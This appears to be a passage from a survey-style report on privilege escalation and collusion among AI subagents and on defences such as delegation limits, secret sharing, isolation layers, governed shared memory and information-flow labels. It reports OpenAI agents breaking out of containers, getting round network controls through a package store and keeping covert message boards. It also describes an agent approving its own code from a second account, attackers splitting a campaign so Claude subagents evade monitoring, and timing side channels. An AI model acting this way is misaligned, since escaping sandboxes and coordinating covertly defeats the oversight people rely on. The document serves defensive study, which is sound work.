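In another case, people supplied the harmful aim. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. Anderson describes how the group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, then gave them to Claude subagents. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from the separate tasks.

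This arrangement is closer to an orchestrator with subagents than the OpenAI incident was, but it is evidence of manipulation, not collusion. The operators divided up the information that would have revealed the plan, so a subagent could contribute to the attack without knowing its purpose. The case shows that a group can carry out a harmful plan that its members might refuse if they saw all of it. Anderson's account does not suggest that the subagents had complementary permissions, so the case is not evidence that a group could reach data that no member could reach alone.

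### Weaknesses in products

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a weakness in Now Assist, a set of agents in ServiceNow's workplace software. No attack using it was known at the time. By default, the agents could discover one another and pass on work. Someone with limited access could plant an instruction in a record. If an agent read the instruction while working for a more senior employee, it could pass a task to a more powerful agent, which could then read or change other records.

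The agents acted with the permissions of the employee who had started the job, not those of the attacker who had planted the instruction. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with an extra step, because the first agent had been exposed to the instruction and the second had the tools to carry it out. The attacker could gain access to records that were closed to them, but the employee could already open those records. Whether the agents formed a strict coalition depends on whether the first agent could have reached the records without the second.

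A weakness in coding agents fits the definition more closely. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a post on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes how one compromised coding agent can change another's settings to free it from its restrictions. Rehberger had earlier shown that some coding agents could change their own settings. Developers of several products then blocked this, but Willison (2025) points out that the problem returns when a user runs different agents, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, on the same computer.

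Suppose two agents have these permissions:

| | First agent's settings | Second agent's settings |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | Cannot change | Can change |
| Second agent | Can change | Cannot change |

Each agent passes a test that checks only whether it can remove its own restrictions, but each can remove the other's. If an attacker compromises the first agent, that agent can loosen the second agent's settings, and the second can then loosen the first's. The first agent gains new powers this way only if both act.

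This is escalation, as when B and M pass rights to C in the company's assistant. Rehberger's case starts with an attacker, so it does not show whether agents would free one another without one. But it does show that widely used products already have complementary permissions of this kind, and that a user can create them just by installing a second agent.

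## Safeguards that divide access among subagents

A user could block the route Rehberger found by denying each coding agent permission to change the other's settings. This applies *least privilege*, the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. To enforce this rule among subagents, the system has to limit each agent's tools, identify which agent is making a request, and trace where that agent's permissions came from.

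### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

A service cannot apply different permissions to two agents that use the same credential. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that runs it. People often lend an agent their account instead. The agent can then do whatever its user can, and its actions are logged as the user's.

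Credentials should also expire when the task ends. NIST notes that developers often deploy short-lived agents without equally short-lived credentials, and leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many of these keys work for anyone who presents them, which is why one agent at OpenAI could post a Hugging Face credential and others could use it. A more secure token works only if the agent also proves that it holds a private cryptographic key. This makes a stolen token useless on its own, but it doesn't prevent relaying. Better credentials also don't close other channels. OpenAI's agents resumed contact within days after the company removed their shared credential.

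### Delegation that can only narrow permissions

When an orchestrator starts a subagent, the subagent can inherit all the orchestrator's permissions or receive a chosen subset. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for the subset, so that an agent retrieving documents for a summary does not inherit write permission. Products often default to inheritance, as Claude Code does for tools.

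*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states the basic rule for delegation. If a parent p delegates to a child c, then

Cap(c) ⊆ Cap(p),

where Cap is the set of permissions each holds. Applying the rule at every step shows that the last member of a chain cannot receive a permission that the first one lacked. But the rule only sets a ceiling. A parent that copies all its permissions to every child complies with it, so somebody still has to choose a suitable subset. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that match permissions to the meaning of the task, a step that may depend on a model. The model can choose badly, but cryptography can stop later agents from widening its choice.

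Current protocols differ in how much of this they enforce. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to outside tools and data, mainly uses OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account. An OAuth extension can record every party in a chain of delegation, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the standard has no mechanism for calculating a smaller set of permissions at each step.

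The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses tokens that carry their own limits and apply to a particular call. In a related design, the *macaroon*, anyone who holds the token can add a restriction, such as a time limit or a permitted recipient. A one-way calculation combines the restriction with the token's signature to produce a new signature. The subagent receives only the new signature, so it cannot reverse the calculation to remove the restriction. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the holder can add restrictions without contacting the original issuer. However, the service that receives the token must be able to interpret them. A database can check "read only, until noon" more easily than "only for preparing reports".

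*AGENTCAP* (2026) adds a check of the whole chain every time an agent uses a token. Each agent signs the token it passes on, and the verifier checks every signature and limit back to the original issuer, and whether any token in the chain has been revoked. If the company revoked B's token, any token that M or C had received through it would stop working too.

Narrowing alone would not make the company's agents obey even the narrow version of its rule. B could still pass its right to read D through M to C, because no recipient would get more than its sender had. C would then hold that right together with the right to write to O, which an administrator gave it separately. Narrowing limits the rights passed along each chain, but not the total that one agent collects from several chains. *AGENTCAP* also requires an explicit rule for each pair of agent types that may delegate, with a maximum chain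 length. The company could use these rules to forbid M from passing B's rights to C, although the route through the notes would remain.

If one orchestrator holds every permission and gives each subagent a subset, the subagents together can reach only what the orchestrator could reach alone. A designer can avoid giving one model that much power by having an ordinary program issue the credentials, but then has to check what the subagents could do together.

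### A policy outside the model

B's right to grant permissions is an example of *discretionary* access control, in which holders of a right can choose to pass it on. Under *mandatory* access control, a fixed policy outside the model determines whether each action is allowed. If the policy forbids a transfer, an agent cannot make it, even after being persuaded that the transfer is harmless.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a system of this kind called SEAgent. They start from a broad definition of escalation. Let T(q) be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a user's request q. An agent escalates if it takes any action τ such that

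τ ∉ T(q).

Actions include both tool calls and messages to other agents. If a user asks for the total wage bill and B writes one person's salary to the notes, B has escalated in this sense, although it has gained no new permission. But if a report requires individual salaries, moving them is part of T(q) and does not count as escalation. Since it is usually impossible to list T(q) in advance, SEAgent enforces general policies instead.

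Ji and colleagues identify five ways an attacker could cause escalation:

- A malicious user gives an agent a harmful instruction.
- A tool returns text that contains one.
- An agent retrieves one from a poisoned database.
- One agent tells another to do something harmful, making it a confused deputy.
- An unverified agent from an outside developer misuses its own tools.

They assume that agents escalate only when an attacker prompts them, so they tested defences against manipulation but not against spontaneous collusion. They do describe collusion between phone apps, in which one app can read email credentials and another can reach the internet. B and C could collude in the same way, but the five attacks don't include this kind of collusion.

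#### How SEAgent tracks calls

For each user request, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has gone. It adds an arrow when a user instructs an agent, an agent calls a tool, a tool or database returns something, or one agent messages another. Tools have labels for what they act on, what they do, how sensitive the action is, and whether their results are private or trustworthy. Agents and databases have simpler labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to that tool against its policies, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

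Suppose a text message contains an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The agent that reads the message passes the request on, and the settings agent tries to call the uninstall tool. SEAgent blocks the call because the graph now connects untrusted outside text to a sensitive action, even though the settings agent never saw the original message.

Another policy blocks any path from highly sensitive personal data to the email tool. If B read a salary and messaged it to C, this policy would stop C from emailing it. The shared notes are harder to handle because, as Ji and colleagues describe the graph, no arrow connects one agent's call to write a file with another agent's later call to read it. The path would therefore break at N. The company could label everything in the notes as sensitive, but SEAgent would then also block reports that use payroll totals.

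SEAgent also allows any action that no policy matches, which is the opposite of least privilege. Users can make permanent exceptions by choosing "always allow" when SEAgent prompts them about an action.

#### Test results

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which one model plans the work and separate, isolated models operate the tools. They used two sets of simulated attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with ranges where results differed by type of harm or data.

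| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result causes a harmful action (InjecAgent) | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool result causes data theft (InjecAgent) | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned database, text reaches the planner (InjecAgent) | 50–80% | 43–55% | 0% |
| Poisoned database, text reaches a tool model (InjecAgent) | 50–80% | 3–6% | 0% |
| All attacks in AgentDojo | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |

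In InjecAgent, SEAgent's policies intervened about as often as attacks succeeded without a defence, so the models were evidently still attempting the attacks and the policies stopped them. This is good evidence that a fixed policy can work when a model's judgement fails. But the researchers wrote the policies for these kinds of attack and checked the labels by hand, so a 0% success rate in these tests doesn't mean the policies are impossible to get around.

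The evidence on attacks between agents is much weaker, because Ji and colleagues found no large test for them and used a single example. In it, a user installed a web search agent that had a hidden instruction to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. Without protection, the lock agent opened it. SEAgent blocked the call because the search agent was labeled "unfiltered", meaning that nobody had verified it. The company built all four of its own agents and would presumably label them trusted, in which case this policy would never apply to them.

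Ji and colleagues tested a single agent on harmless tasks and measured false blocks and speed. "Correct" is the share of tool calls that matched the expected ones.

| Tools needed | Correct: no defence / SEAgent | False blocks: IsolateGPT / SEAgent | Seconds per task: no defence / SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% / 75% | 5.3% / 0% | 10.8 / 9.0 |
| Two | 79% / 71% | 18.3% / 0% | 10.4 / 11.2 |
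| Three or more | 63% / 68% | 5.9% / 5.1% | 15.5 / 12.8 |

SEAgent made only two false blocks, both after an agent had looked something up on Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as untrusted.

These results exclude SEAgent's memory module. SEAgent clears each agent's context between requests, and the module brings back earlier material that seems relevant. In a separate test with the module on, correctness on two-tool tasks was 50%, against 74% for the unprotected agent, although SEAgent did better on the other tasks. Average time rose from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6. Losing about a third of the correct calls on two-tool tasks is serious, though Ji and colleagues call the overall drop in correctness, from 73% to 68%, modest.

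The researchers also tested teams of nine agents on travel planning and teams of five on mortgage applications. SEAgent achieved 74% of the travel goals and 63% of the mortgage goals, compared with 72% and 52% for ordinary teams, and used about a third fewer tokens. Each policy check took less than a hundredth of a second. However, the researchers did not enforce the policies in these tests, so the results don't show how often SEAgent would block legitimate teamwork.

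### Checking the group's combined permissions

To find dangerous coalitions, a designer can start with the outcomes to prevent. For each outcome, the designer lists the permissions it requires, identifies the agents that have or could acquire them, and checks whether anything connects those agents, such as a shared file or the right to grant permissions. For the company, this search finds B, C and the notes.

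Starting from forbidden combinations of permissions keeps the work manageable, because twenty agents can form 1,048,575 coalitions. If only two of them can read payroll data and five others can send messages outside, only ten pairs need checking, although other agents may connect the two agents in a pair. The system should repeat the check whenever somebody creates a subagent, changes a permission or adds a shared store. The program that issues credentials could do this automatically and refuse any permission that would complete a forbidden combination.

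Sometimes the work requires the combination, as when the company's reports include payroll totals. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes how the Bounded Agents system instead records the actions taken during a session and rejects forbidden combinations. To catch a coalition, the record has to cover all the agents. If B and C had separate records, B's would show only that it had read D, and C's would show only that it had written to O. With a shared record, the system could block outgoing messages after any agent had read D. But that would also block harmless reports, and it would miss a salary that was kept in the notes and sent in a later session, which would start with an empty record.

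Agents from different organizations are harder to check. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "split-knowledge cartel", in which one organization's agent holds confidential data and another's controls payments or equipment. Legal and privacy rules may prevent the organizations from combining their logs, so nobody can see the full sequence of the agents' actions.

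### Requiring several approvals

Another safeguard is to require several agents or people to approve an action. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a type of delegation that is valid only if a set number of parties authorize it. Like the separation-of-duty policies described earlier, this raises the number of parties that must collude. A server can count the approvals, but it then holds the full permission and could misuse or leak it.

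*Secret sharing*, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids having a single holder. Suppose the company encrypts its payroll table and wants any three of five agents to be able to recover the key. For a simple example, let the key be 7 and do all arithmetic modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The company picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and forms

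f(x) = 7 + 4x + 3x² (mod 17).

It gives each agent one value of f and then deletes the key and the formula.

| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 14 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Three points determine a quadratic curve, so any three agents can recover f(0), which is the key. Agents 1, 2 and 3 would calculate

3 × 14 − 3 × 10 + 12 = 24 ≡ 7 (mod 17).

Two agents learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one curve passes through their two points. Real systems use much larger numbers.

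If each agent independently misbehaves with probability 5%, the chance that at least three of the five do so is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

If all five are copies of a model that always fail together, the chance is 5%, the same as for one agent. Even a little correlation matters. Suppose the agents fail or behave as a block 10% of the time and act independently otherwise. The chance is then

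0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 0.6%,

about five times the independent figure.

Requiring all five agents to take part would make misuse less likely but legitimate access less reliable. If each agent independently had a 5% chance of being unavailable, access would fail about 23% of the time if all five were required, but only 0.12% of the time if any three were enough.

The approvers should therefore differ from one another, as Drexler advised for critics. They also need separate identities, or one agent could supply several approvals, much as the Mythos 5 agent endorsed its own code from a second account. Ko and colleagues warn that voting fails when colluding agents make up the required majority. Human approvers may be less likely to make the same mistakes as the agents, but NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking.

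Secret sharing also stops protecting the key once somebody reconstructs it. If B received the key to calculate a wage total, it could keep the key or copy a salary to the notes. The company may find it more useful to require approvals for messages sent through O, where the approvers can see what is about to be sent.

### Official guidance

Official guidance has concentrated on identifying and restricting individual agents. In their draft paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked for public comments on how to identify agents, handle delegation and establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that a single agent has combined, but they did not ask about separate agents that each hold part of the data.

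The closest official advice on agents acting together is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA wrote for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Its voluntary advice includes least privilege, disposable infrastructure, limits on communication between agents "to prevent unauthorized coordination", and mapping and restricting unauthorized communication channels. These measures would have helped against the message boards at OpenAI. However, the recommended technical controls do not include testing which agents could jointly reach forbidden data through permitted channels, such as the company's notes.

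*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to groups of agents. The AI agent initiative from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security advice, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Data leakage was among the least covered categories, with an average score of 1.34 on a three-point scale. These scores are only a rough guide, because the researchers used AI to generate the initial list of threats. They also report that no framework covers most of any category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's overall score unless coverage is measured differently in each case.

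NIST is still developing more specific guidance. Its draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them is open for comment until December 18, 2026 (NIST, 2026). NIST also plans sets of security controls for different kinds of AI, which federal agencies have called "super intelligence" since an executive order in September. On October 20, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed multi-agent systems among five proposed uses but included a draft outline only for predictive AI.

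## Safeguards that isolate subagents and govern shared memory

Even with narrow permissions, data can still pass from B to C through the notes N, because B has good reason to write there and C has good reason to read there. The company could close this route by cutting off contact between the agents, checking who may read each entry in the notes, or attaching a restriction to payroll data that carries over to every copy an agent makes.

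### Layers of isolation

Designers can separate agents at several levels, and each level leaves some paths open.

| Layer | What it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process or container | Each agent's running programs and files | The shared operating system, and any folder both agents can open |
| Virtual machine | Each agent's operating system | The shared hardware, and any service both machines can reach |
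| Network | The addresses each agent can reach | Any permitted service that stores data or forwards requests |
| Separate stores and indexes | What each agent saves | Messages, copies made by the orchestrator, and covert channels |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past more than one of these layers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran its tests in containers and controlled their network access separately. On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its container, and a second agent did the same independently that night. When the second agent tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got around those controls by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a package store that agents were allowed to use.

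OpenAI based its redesign on the assumption that agents may compromise any single program, service or machine. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. One layer is part of the sandbox and the other belongs to the wider group of machines, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox still faces the outer layer. High-risk jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached pages for specific purposes. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services these jobs can reach, since any of them could become a route around the boundary.

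The work on supporting services matters most for coalitions, because network controls limit what can leave the system and the agents' message board was inside it. A separate package store for each sandbox would have prevented the board, as would a shared store that agents could not change in any way. A store that accepts no files can still leave a narrow channel if it fetches packages on request. One agent could request an obscure package, and another could tell from the store's response time that somebody had already requested it. OpenAI was still making many of these changes when it described them, so they are more a plan than a tested result.

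Isolation can also unintentionally make a job impossible, as it did for the agent that attacked the package store on May 8. Designers who remove access should therefore check that agents can still finish their work.

### The cost of separate stores

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current frameworks usually either let agents share all their memory, which leaks private data, or give each agent a store that no other agent can open, which prevents them from using one another's findings.

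*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and isolated memory in a system where six specialist agents, each with access to a different knowledge base, answered questions for five users. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory reduced calls to the knowledge bases and other resources by up to 61%. Isolated agents were only slightly less accurate, so isolation mainly caused duplicated work. Agents with unrelated questions would gain less from sharing.

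### Shared memory with access rules

A governed shared memory is a compromise between these extremes. Each entry records who wrote it, which sources it came from, who may read it and whether it is still valid. The memory service checks these records whenever an agent uses the entry, so each agent needs its own credential. Ding and colleagues propose properties that should still hold after agents copy and summarize entries. For example, the set of permitted readers should not grow, the origin should remain traceable, and deleting a source should also affect entries derived from it.

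Rezazadeh and colleagues base the right to read an entry on its origin. For an entry m, let A(m) be the agents that contributed to it and R(m) the resources they used. An agent a working for a user u may read m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u) and R(m) ⊆ R(a),

where A(u) is the set of agents the user may currently call and R(a) is the set of resources the agent may currently use.

If B writes a salary to the notes, R(m) includes the payroll table D. C has no right to D, so it cannot read the entry. The rule also limits pooling, because only an agent with rights to both the staff list and the salary table could read an entry that combines them. Because the service uses current permissions, an agent that loses its right to a table also loses access to old entries that draw on it.

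However, the same rule would stop C from reading the total wage bill, because that comes from D too. Rezazadeh and colleagues let designers add a step that redacts or anonymizes an entry before agents share it. Security then depends partly on that step, and the researchers acknowledge that language models may sometimes breach a policy.

Rezazadeh and colleagues at Accenture tested their own design on synthetic questions and existing benchmarks. In one test, they gradually granted and then withdrew permissions for five users and five agents. Users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time. The permission checks worked in that test, but it didn't measure how much the text of shared entries revealed.

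#### A commercial memory service

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports tests of MemClaw, a commercial service that the researchers' own group built. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and report several unflattering results. MemClaw is designed to let an entry be visible to one agent, a team, a whole customer organization or a specially restricted group.

The researchers set up four teams of six agents. One agent in each team saved two secrets, one for its team and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of the 192 searches, 164 should have failed, but 72 of those (44%) returned the secret. The searches used a credential that covered the whole customer organization and relied on a filter to limit the results to one team. The result therefore shows that the filter was unreliable, but it doesn't show how much an agent would see with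 its own credential. In another test, none of 80 searches from outside a team found the team's facts, so the leak rate evidently depends on the setup.

The researchers also found that an agent with its own credential could open another team's entry if it knew the entry's identifier. MemClaw identified the agent making the request, but the code that handled these requests checked only the customer organization. An agent that could find an entry could therefore have given its identifier to an agent that wasn't allowed to read the entry. After a fix the next day, none of 36 such requests succeeded.

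MemClaw marks an old entry as outdated when a new one contradicts it. This worked in all 90 trials where the service accepted both entries. But the service rejected 206 of the 400 entries in the test, mostly as duplicates, before checking for contradictions. A correction often has nearly the same wording as the entry it corrects, so a duplicate filter can reject the correction and leave the old entry marked as current. With checking and processing, the median write took about 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% took more than 19 seconds.

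#### Restrictions on derived entries

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested *MAP-Graph*, a design in which a summary inherits the restrictions on its sources. Only agents allowed to read every source may read the summary, and if no agent qualifies, only its writer may. MAP-Graph removes forbidden entries before ranking the rest, so a forbidden entry cannot get through by being highly relevant. It then ranks entries with untrustworthy origins lower. Before an agent acts, MAP-Graph checks the supporting entries again and requires a trust score of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones.

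Wang and colleagues compared MAP-Graph with other designs on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software and research. The last three columns give percentages of the relevant cases, and a dash means agents attempted no forbidden reads.

| Memory design | Task success | Exactly right decision | Private data leaked | Forbidden reads succeeded | Revoked permission ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
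| No memory | 65.5% | 40.4% | 32.4% | – | 39.8% |
| One shared store | 67.3% | 40.9% | 20.9% | 100% | 47.6% |
| Separate stores | 69.2% | 41.6% | 18.0% | – | 40.0% |
| Adapted version of Collaborative Memory | 69.1% | 41.9% | 19.3% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Agents with no memory still leaked in 32.4% of the private-data cases because the test counts any case in which the system allowed the forbidden action as a leak. Much of MAP-Graph's advantage comes from its final check on actions rather than from its memory. Without that check, unsafe actions rose from 1.5% to 27%, although forbidden reads remained at zero.

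Removing the permission filter raised task success to 96.0% and the share of exactly right decisions by about six percentage points, to 78.6%, but it also let every attempted forbidden read succeed. A tester who looked only at final results would have preferred the version without the filter.

Wang and colleagues wrote the benchmark, adapted the competing designs themselves and gave MAP-Graph explicit labels for ownership, trust and permissions. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a store with missing or incorrect labels. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 91 long episodes and 2,218 hidden checks, found a consistent tension between making shared memory useful, controlling access to it and forgetting deleted data.

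### Labels that travel with the data

A memory service's rules protect data only while agents use that service. *Information-flow control* attaches a label to the data and to anything an agent derives from it. Before an agent acts, the system combines the labels on everything that may have influenced the action, and blocks the action if the combined labels forbid it.

Suppose the company labels its payroll data "internal" and bans internal data from the outbox O.

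| Step | Permission check | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| B reads a salary from D | Allowed | B's context becomes internal |
| B writes the salary to N | Allowed | The note becomes internal |
| C reads the note | Allowed | C's context becomes internal |
| C tries to write to O | Allowed | The system refuses |

Each agent has the permission it needs for its own steps, so checking permissions separately allows all four steps. The label stops the last step because it stays with the data, even if C rewords the note. It also blocks the route through M, since C's context would become internal if C received the right to read D directly. But the notes must store the label with each entry, or the connection is lost there, as it is in SEAgent's graph.

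In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested FIDES, a system of this kind that they built at Microsoft. Its labels record who may read the data and whether the data is trusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES can refuse to send data unless every recipient may read it, and can refuse an important action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

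With these rules, a single untrusted email can restrict everything an ordinary agent does afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, and a separate model with no tools can summarize them if necessary. The summary goes into another variable that inherits the original's restrictions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, no attack succeeded against either. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

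| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The checks provided the security, and the variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. FIDES still completed only about half as many banking and Slack tasks as an unprotected agent. Some failures were intended, as when a banking task required the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file. FIDES also did better with a stronger model, beating the basic agent with checks by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a reasoning model.

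The guarantee covers direct flows of data, but not what someone could infer from the order or timing of an agent's actions. B could still signal part of a salary by choosing whether to call a particular tool. Noninterference would rule this out, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because an agent that had called a tool able to read confidential data could no longer call any tool able to write public data.

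### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates planning from data. One model reads the user's instruction and writes a program to carry it out. Another model processes untrusted data but cannot change the program. The software running the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against the policies before calling a tool.

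Protecting every agent this way doesn't necessarily protect the group, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treat the planted text as data, so it doesn't change their plans. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to a notification agent. That agent treats the whole request as trusted instructions and sends the email.

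Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and preserves the record of where the data came from. In tests with five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, so the example is better evidence of the weakness than the 0.2% average. Agents using multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models. Monitoring can have a similar gap, because watching each agent separately may miss harm spread across several.

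These tests measured whether attackers could change an agent's plan. The researchers turned off CaMeL's data policies, so the results don't show how well labels prevent leaks. The tests also covered only hierarchies in which one agent calls another. B and C can exchange data through N without either calling the other, so N would have to preserve the labels too.

Other systems apply restrictions over longer periods or to more kinds of interaction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes GAAP, which keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, and SafeFlow, which passes risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages, tool use and agents' states. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) recommends checking data each time before it reaches another agent, and changing or removing a value only if that agent has no right to it. Agents that are all allowed to see the data can then still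 cooperate usefully.

### When labels block too much

Labels tend to spread to harmless data, which researchers call *label creep*. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), tracking labels through a language model is an unsolved problem, so the model's output has to carry the labels of everything in its input. If B reads a salary and then writes a note about office hours, the system labels that note internal. Once C reads the note, C can no longer send any report. If the agents keep their memories, the restriction can last beyond the task.

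Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in different arrangements of agents without using language models. Each task had 20 tool calls, and an agent that encountered sensitive data kept the sensitive label permanently. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under that label.

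With five working agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central orchestrator raised this share by about 5 percentage points above the best arrangement for the task. This is the usual way to organize subagents, and it was the worst of the four standard arrangements tested. The orchestrator collects labels from every agent and passes them on. A ring of agents raised the share by about 3 points, and direct links between all the agents matched the best arrangement.

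Direct links add paths to monitor, and their number grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Gregory and colleagues found that labels spread less when more agents shared the work or when a few agents held all the sensitive tools, as B does in the company, but no arrangement eliminated the problem. Their simulation didn't measure how many tasks would fail, and a call can run under a sensitive label without the system blocking it. Anthropic's practice of having subagents save results and return short references should also help, as long as the orchestrator doesn't open the files.

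A useful system therefore needs *declassification*, a controlled way to remove labels. The company could have an ordinary program, instead of B, calculate the total wage bill and release only that number, or it could ask a person to approve releases. To limit these requests, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) asks the data's owner only when it finds a genuine decision about access.

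FIDES's design also allows policies that depend on how much information an answer can carry. A policy might release a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, while blocking free text. But 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough to reveal a 20-bit salary, so the company would have to limit the number of answers as well as their length.
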